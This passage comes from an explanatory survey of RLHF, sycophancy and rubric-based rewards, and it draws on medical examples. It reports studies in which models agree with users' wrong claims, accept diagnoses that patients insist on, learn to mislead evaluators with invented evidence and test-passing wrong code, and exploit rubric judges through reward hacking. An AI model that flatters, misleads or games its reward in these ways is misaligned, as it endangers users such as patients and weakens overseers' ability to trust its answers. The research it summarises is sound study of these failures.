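| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims fits the conjecture, but the collections differ in many other ways. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. A reward model could still learn from the valid claims that raters prefer agreement, and then favor agreement with invalid claims too.

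### Patients who are sure of the wrong answer

Agreement is most dangerous when users act on it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, similar to asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason.

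Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 300 examples raised its refusal rate on unfamiliar cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. Chen and colleagues consider the result a good balance between safety and usefulness, but the tuned model also refused 5 of 20 sensible requests. A second model, Llama 3 8B, refused 8 of 20.

Newer models still sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis when a patient insists on it. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases in conversation with a simulated patient. After the first diagnosis, the patient insisted three times on a different disease without adding any symptoms. When the patient's suggestion was wrong but close to the right diagnosis, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the disease was invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never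 adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, but the older Gemma-3-27B did in half.

The models seem to respond more to the pushback than to the suggestion. When a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis more often than they did for most patients who named one. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since the first diagnosis was often wrong on the harder cases, but adopting the patient's incorrect suggestion was always a mistake.

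*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found a similar problem when simulated patients pressed 20 models for medication or resisted seeking care. Instructions against sycophancy helped several models but didn't eliminate unsafe agreement. None of these medical studies can show how much of the behaviour comes from raters. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

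### Written principles in place of raters

A developer can use a language model instead of people to compare answers. In this method, called AI feedback, the model follows written principles, such as an instruction to prefer the truthful answer, and the developer trains the reward model on its choices. Anthropic introduced a version called constitutional AI in 2022. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods, because the bias they describe comes from people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues also found some direct evidence. When they put a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation, Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers.

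But principles can encourage agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a judge whose instructions emphasised one of 20 values or its opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of test cases after training with instructions that emphasised a value and 36.9% after training with instructions that emphasised its opposite, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral judge.

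The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they were likely to produce it. Values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. A bad principle is also easier to correct than a rater's bias, because anyone can read the faulty sentence and delete it.

It may be harder to find a judge that applies the principles consistently. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested 15 language models as possible replacements for raters and found that explicit social pressure made them comply almost universally.

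### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters who want the truth can still miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes those errors harder to spot. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program.

The reward for the question-answering policy came from either a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

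The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues checked their decisions on 250 questions per task against the known answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
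|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the policies more correct. Readers did worse than chance when they judged answers from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model. That policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and the trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed every test the students tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy got more answers right and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

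*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious faults in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that GPT-4o estimated 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. In a reproduction, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. For the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

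They repaired the setup that used the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

The rebuttal seems right that the question-answering results don't show what ordinary RLHF does, since no competent developer would hide the passage from both models. The results do show, more narrowly, that when neither the policy nor the reward model it learned from could find the truth, the policy's arguments fooled real people. Both models sometimes lack facts they need for medical advice too. In the case of the unconscious neighbour, neither can find out how she is breathing.

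*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test where the model acts as a shopping assistant, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Is checking easier than producing?

RLHF depends on people recognising good answers they couldn't have written. People can often judge work this way in everyday life; for example, anyone can tell whether a plumber has stopped a tap from dripping. It is much harder to confirm that something has no hidden fault, such as a bug that no test has triggered, especially after training has favoured the faults the checker overlooks.

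Sometimes the checker can demand work that is easier to check. For example, it is very hard to confirm that a large number is the product of two large primes, unless whoever made the number also supplies the primes, which are easy to multiply. Similarly, a rater can prefer medical advice that cites a source for each dose. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could report low confidence, but they couldn't ask for a readable version of a tangled program.

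A claimed error is also usually easier to check than a whole answer. The students who approved wrong programs couldn't find a failing input in the ten minutes they had, but they could have run one in seconds if an AI critic had given it to them. Debate takes this further by having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, as in the 2018 game with handwritten digits, so that exposing the other's mistakes helps each model win.

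Wen and colleagues recommend research on both aids but tested neither. They cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. However, they note that most work of this kind hasn't included tests on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

Even if every error a critic reports is real, correcting those errors doesn't show that none are left. If people reject a valid criticism because they can't follow it, they will rarely discover that they were wrong, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that this seldom happens.

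Expert raters with more time are a simpler remedy. The Skywork team found that human filtering improved its reward model more when raters could use search engines and other tools. A doctor would also catch drug errors that a crowdworker would miss. But expert time is expensive, and physicians disagree about many HealthBench replies. For medical facts, money seems better spent on a critic that points out a wrong dose and a rater who can look it up than on more unaided comparisons.

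### Majorities, minorities and the fitted score

Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer B for 51% of raters and 10 points worse for the other 49%. A is worse by an average of 4.4 points, but it wins 51% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. As in the cover letter example, a model trained hard enough on these scores would give A almost every time.

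Real comparisons carry some information about how strong people's preferences are, because people with slight preferences choose less consistently. If the 51% chose A only 60% of the time and everyone else always chose B, A would win 31% of comparisons. The example is a worst case because it assumes that even people with slight preferences choose with perfect consistency.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. An AI system advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the system learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

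The raters' income affects their choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in such cases, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. For $n$ answers, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

which is how often answer $a$ beats the other answers on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit them.

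The ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and we add an answer C that everyone likes less than B, but that the other 49% still prefer to A. A beats each of the others 51% of the time. B beats A 49% of the time and C every time, for an average of 74.5%. B now scores higher than A, although no rater has changed their mind about the two.

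Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover it, but only if one person's seven means the same as another's. The average isn't always the right target, since a few people with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

Some recorded choices may not reflect a preference. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that developers should establish whether raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Wu also found that corrupting enough labels to halve the reward signal barely changed the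 reward model's accuracy on pairs, so the usual tests may not reveal the problem.

### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

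where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ suggests that people judge the answer by different standards. A developer can then inspect such answers or score them cautiously, using a value near the bottom of the range.

They tried this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of choices scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The best cautious version did so for 13.4%. It predicted which response raters found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

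A cautious score works well when safety is one of the standards. It seems less useful for the college adviser, because leaving out the grant badly hurts a few students while including it annoys many. A cautious score would protect those few students only if the comparisons showed how much they stood to lose.

Developers can also adapt replies to individual users or groups. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. An AI college adviser that knew a student's family income could mention the grant only when it was relevant.

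However, adapting to users can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, and the questions were written to invite agreement, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

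Expert raters and critics can explain what the Pell Grant is worth to a low-income student, but they can't make the other students want to read about it. A written principle could require the adviser to mention financial aid whenever a student might qualify. Whoever writes the principle would then decide whether aid gets mentioned, and the decision would no longer depend on how many high-income students were among the raters.

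## How do written rubrics turn a judgement into a reward?

A principle such as "mention financial aid to any student who might qualify" covers one aspect of a reply, while a rubric covers several. HealthBench uses rubrics to test finished models, but the scores can also serve as rewards during training. A developer can then state what a good answer contains instead of having a network infer it from thousands of comparisons.

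### From criteria to a number

A person or a language model first writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. During training, the policy writes a group of answers to the prompt, and the judge decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward, like a HealthBench score, is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total available:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

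Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge decides that answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares the rewards within the group. *Rubrics as Rewards* points out that the formula gives the RLVR reward when there is a single criterion and a program replaces the judge.

Suppose a parent writes only "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
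|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Asks the baby's age | 5 | Met | Met |
| Advises fluids | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 15/25 = 0.60 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

GRPO treats the two answers as equally good, but if the baby is six weeks old, answer A is better because only it tells the parent to get urgent care. Answer B asks the baby's age, so a second reply could still give the warning. But the reward covers only the first reply, and a worried parent may stop reading after the advice about fluids.

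The warning is already worth 10 points, twice as many as any other criterion, but meeting two 5-point criteria earns just as much. If the warning were worth more than 10 points, answer A would score higher. If it were worth more than 15, an answer that gave only the warning would outscore one that met only the other three criteria.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose measuring this weakness as the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If the warning is the only core criterion, the fever rubric's figure is 60%. They also compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computer tasks with a panel's view of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the rubrics, the experts tended to give more weight to criteria that the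 panel considered less essential. However, GPT-5.5 played all five members of each panel, so the experts may have been right in some of these cases.

Dividing by the total puts scores for different prompts on the same scale. It doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because every answer to a prompt has the same total and GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Rubrics with penalties can produce negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench keeps these for individual conversations and limits only the average to between 0 and 1. A model with a reported score of 0 may therefore have had a negative average.

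### Training on 20,000 medical rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science questions. The questions and their reference answers came from existing collections. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, using the reference answers as a substitute for an expert's guidance. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and GPT-4o mini judged the trained model's answers.

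One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric labels the formula and the safe dose "essential" and three other criteria "important", including an explanation of why the first dose should be only partial.

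The researchers tried two ways to turn such a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program applies the formula. The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfall" criteria, which cover common mistakes. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

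The bicarbonate rubric has a total weight of 5.3. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, but then recommends giving all 780 milliequivalents at once, gets at least 1.7 of the 5.3, a normalized score of at least 0.32. Under implicit aggregation, where a judge considers the criteria together and gives a single rating, the same answer could get 1 out of 10 for its dangerous dose, but nobody could check how the judge had weighed the criteria. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall.

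The paper is inconsistent about how to word pitfalls. Its main text words them positively, so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. But its instructions to GPT-4o ask for descriptions of the mistake itself, and one pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks". If the judge took that wording literally, explicit aggregation rewarded the mistake, which could be one reason explicit aggregation did worse.

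*Rubrics as Rewards* reports that its best version improved on the baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The baseline was a model trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric or a reference answer. The gains are percentages of the baseline's score, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 35%, for example, to about 37.5%. The gains over a model trained with a judge that also saw the reference answer were small.

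The researchers ran another experiment on HealthBench itself to compare model-written rubrics with physician-written ones. They trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
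| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer closed about two thirds of the 12-point gap between the judge's rating alone and the best rubric. Rubrics that the model wrote without a reference answer did barely better than a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric. When the model wrote rubrics from a reference answer, they did about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

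In another comparison, removing labels such as "essential" and "optional" raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. So careful weighting may matter less on average than the fever example suggests. However, an average over 1,000 conversations could hide a few dangerous ties.

### Making physicians' criteria go further

HealthBench's physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, so no list applies directly to a new patient's question. Two projects have tried to use the physicians' work for more training.

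In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the physicians' criteria as examples. For each new medical dialogue, their system, ORBIT, searches HealthBench for similar conversations and criteria and shows them to a language model, which writes a rubric. They reserved the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of the benchmark, for testing. Training on 2,082 dialogues with about 25,000 generated criteria raised the HealthBench-Hard score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 7.0 to 27.5. With 28,000 dialogues, the score reached 37.3. GPT-4.1 scored 13.2 on the same test.

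That is a large gain for a 4-billion-parameter model, and the physicians' examples seem to have produced much of it. In a smaller comparison with a different test judge, the untrained model scored 7.2. It scored 10.7 after training on rubrics that a model wrote without the examples, and 17.9 after training on rubrics written with them. The examples may have made the criteria medically better, but they may also have made them more like the test's, since the examples and the test came from the same benchmark project. ORBIT did filter out criteria that closely matched the test's.

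In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) instead looked for criteria that physicians kept repeating. They took the HealthBench criteria for tasks involving health data, such as summarising laboratory results, and grouped those with similar meanings. Experts refined the groups, and two of them checked 500 of the assignments. This produced 29 reusable criteria, including one against inventing clinical information and one for seeking clarification when a task is unclear.

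For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria from a set of 29, choosing 11.5 on average. Irrelevant criteria add noise to the reward, as when a rule about the format of a clinical note is applied to a question about a diagnosis. On unseen health-data conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with selection and 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every prompt.

On the same kind of task, models trained with Health-SCORE did about as well as models trained on the physicians' criteria for each conversation, though Yang and colleagues trained each version only once. They say the method "does not eliminate the need for expert supervision entirely", and they built it from the kind of expensive rubric it is meant to replace.

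Health-SCORE weights every selected criterion equally, adding one point for each good feature and subtracting one for each fault. This is easy to compute, but in the fever example equal weights would give the answer without the warning a higher score (0.75) than the answer with it (0.50).

### How good are model-written rubrics?

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had an 8-billion-parameter model write five rubrics for each of many pairs of answers, in which the worse answer was the more polished one. GPT-5 graded the rubrics. On 300 pairs with at least one good and one bad rubric, a judge built from the same model chose the better answer this often:

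| Rubric | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Bad | 49.3% | 39.6% |

Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the better answer from the worse one. But the bad rubrics still led judges to reject answers they would otherwise have chosen. To counter this, Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to label each rubric helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones.

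In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people still wrote much better rubrics than language models did. Seven language models judged 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, first with rubrics they had written themselves and then with rubrics from human annotators. The human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. GPT-5.1's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 82.9%. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't close the gap.

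One prompt in the test asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% and calculates the result. A rubric for the feverish baby could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded detailed advice but not asking the baby's age.

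This gap seems to conflict with the HealthBench experiment, where rubrics from a model did as well as those from physicians. However, the model in that experiment had a reference answer, while the judges in *RubricBench* had only the prompt. The pairs in *RubricBench* were also unusually deceptive; in some, for example, the wrong answer was longer or more confident. When the policy's answers differ more obviously, a mediocre rubric may rank most of them correctly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, even rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, only about three points below the score with physicians' rubrics.

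Medical rubrics written by a model also leave out much of what physicians look for. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) split the physicians' criteria for 254 HealthBench conversations into single requirements and had a judge count how many each generated rubric covered. GPT-4o covered about 41% when it wrote the rubric in one step, and a system that first looked up medical sources covered 50.2%. Some of the missing requirements may be one physician's preference, but a policy trained on the rubric gets no reward for meeting any of them.

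Newer models will probably write better rubrics than these did, but the mistakes in the answers will also become harder to spot, as *Rubricon* (2026) notes. Its method improves model-written rubrics automatically, but the paper still recommends that experts review every rubric, which takes much less time than writing one from scratch.

### Does a rubric remove the learned reward model?

A rubric removes the need to collect comparisons and train a preference reward model on them, but the reward still depends on a learned model because the judge is a trained network. If an answer tells the parent that "young babies with a fever should usually see someone soon", a program can add 10 points or 0, but the judge has to decide whether that sentence counts as a warning about urgent care.

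ORBIT's results depended on which model acted as judge. When the 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers during training, its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 7.2 to 13.6. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it rose to 17.9. Wang and colleagues also asked a physician to check 681 verdicts from a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and the physician agreed with 79.6% of them. They chose cases on which language models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases may be higher.

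A judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. With human-written rubrics, the best judges in *RubricBench* were still wrong about 15% of the time. One judge marked an answer as lacking the complete code the rubric required, but still chose it for its better explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) write in *Autorubric* that rubrics "structure evaluation but do not eliminate these failures", which include inconsistency and a preference for answers in a certain position.

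Rubrics narrow the judge's task, which helps weak judges most. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0% when the judge rated answers freely and 26.7% when it had a rubric. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rubric raised the score less, from 25.3% to 27.9%.

*Rubrics as Rewards* had no preference reward model among its baselines, so its gains can't show that rubrics work better than one. In the two experiments described earlier that made this comparison, ordinary rubrics did no better than a preference reward model. Only the refined rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* clearly did better.

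The strongest reason to use rubrics is that people can read and correct them, as they can with written principles. A doctor who sees that the fever rubric gives the same score to two answers of unequal quality can change a weight from 10 to 16, and the next round of training will use the new weight.

Someone has to check that the rubrics are sound. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain about 155,000 criteria, and a doctor spending 30 seconds on each would need about 1,300 hours, or most of a working year. Language models can't yet reliably replace the doctor. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify them. It gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

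A doctor could review Health-SCORE's 29 general criteria in an afternoon. However, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that general criteria depend more on the judge's own knowledge than specific ones do. A judge can check "says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care" by reading the answer, but to check "gives correct advice about urgency", it must already know that a fever at that age needs urgent care.

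## Do medical answers improve when a model is trained on rubrics?

Most of the evidence that rubric training improves medical answers comes from HealthBench, which also scores answers with rubrics. A model could learn what rubrics tend to reward and raise its HealthBench score without giving better advice. In 2026 several teams tested for this by comparing the training reward with other measures of quality, including the verdicts of judges that had no rubric.

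### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with model-written rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. Every 25 steps, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts against the same kind of rubric. On the model's answers from before this training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

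When the training judge's score goes up, either the answers have improved or the policy has found more ways to get undeserved credit. To separate these, the researchers looked only at criteria that the judge had just started to mark as met. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

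$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects 39 points' worth, the rate is 39%. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rate started at roughly 39% and climbed to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In repeats of the GPT-4o mini run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

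The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more, because as the policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's random mistakes will make up a growing share of the new credit even if their number stays the same. But the panel's scores also suggest that something went wrong. In the GPT-4o mini run, the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising.

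HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, followed the same pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain but staying well above the untrained model. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

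### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 times a judge wrongly gave credit in their medical and science runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, a judge might accept an answer that asks the baby's age when the criterion also requires it to explain why age matters. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. For example, it might mention fever in young babies without saying that they need urgent care.

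GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

The panel also makes mistakes, so some of the 15% to 21% may be its errors. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro F1 to measure each model's agreement with medical experts on a separate set of answers the experts had graded. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 80.2. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3.

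### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature:

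$$r_{\text{biased}}=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. Because the policy trains on the total while the researchers also record the clean score, they can see when the two diverge.

Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on HealthBench and on a collection of instruction-following tasks, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, it began to exploit the blessings at step 68, the favoured words at step 91 and self-praise only at step 460. A feature that appeared more often in good answers early in training was generally exploited sooner, presumably because the ordinary reward was already making it more common.

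The self-praise bias took longest to appear on HealthBench and did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Because these two training runs differed only in the bonus for self-praise, they give stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of two judges can. However, the planted biases are much simpler than real ones, and the "clean" score still comes from a model.

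A developer might catch such problems by reading the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different stages of training without seeing the clean scores. Its best version found all six cases. It placed the start of the problem within 16 steps of the reference in five cases and 82 steps late in the other.

### A signal for when to stop

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average of

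$$\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with a weak judge it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

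In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the medical rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with GPT-4o mini never raised the score above 0.38. The rubrics often contain the required facts, so part of the 0.75 comes from copying, but the model could evidently write most of the content when the prompt specified what to include.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

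Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the final GPT-OSS-120B medical policy with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The training run had looked successful by other measures, since the exploitation rate was low, the HealthBench score had risen, and the gap kept closing until the end.

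The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and the share of these that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6% of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

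As answers met more of the criteria for including something, they contained more claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria they met. The judges were told to rate correctness by the number of false claims, with five or more earning the lowest mark, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score worse. The lower correctness rating therefore doesn't mean that the policy had lost medical knowledge. Counting false claims is a sensible way to rate medical advice, since a patient might act on any of them.

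The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench's own conversations, where answers became only about two thirds longer. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 407 of 718 decided comparisons, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. So the claim that rubric training made answers worse depends partly on the questions people ask.

### Nearly 11,000 characters about a fever

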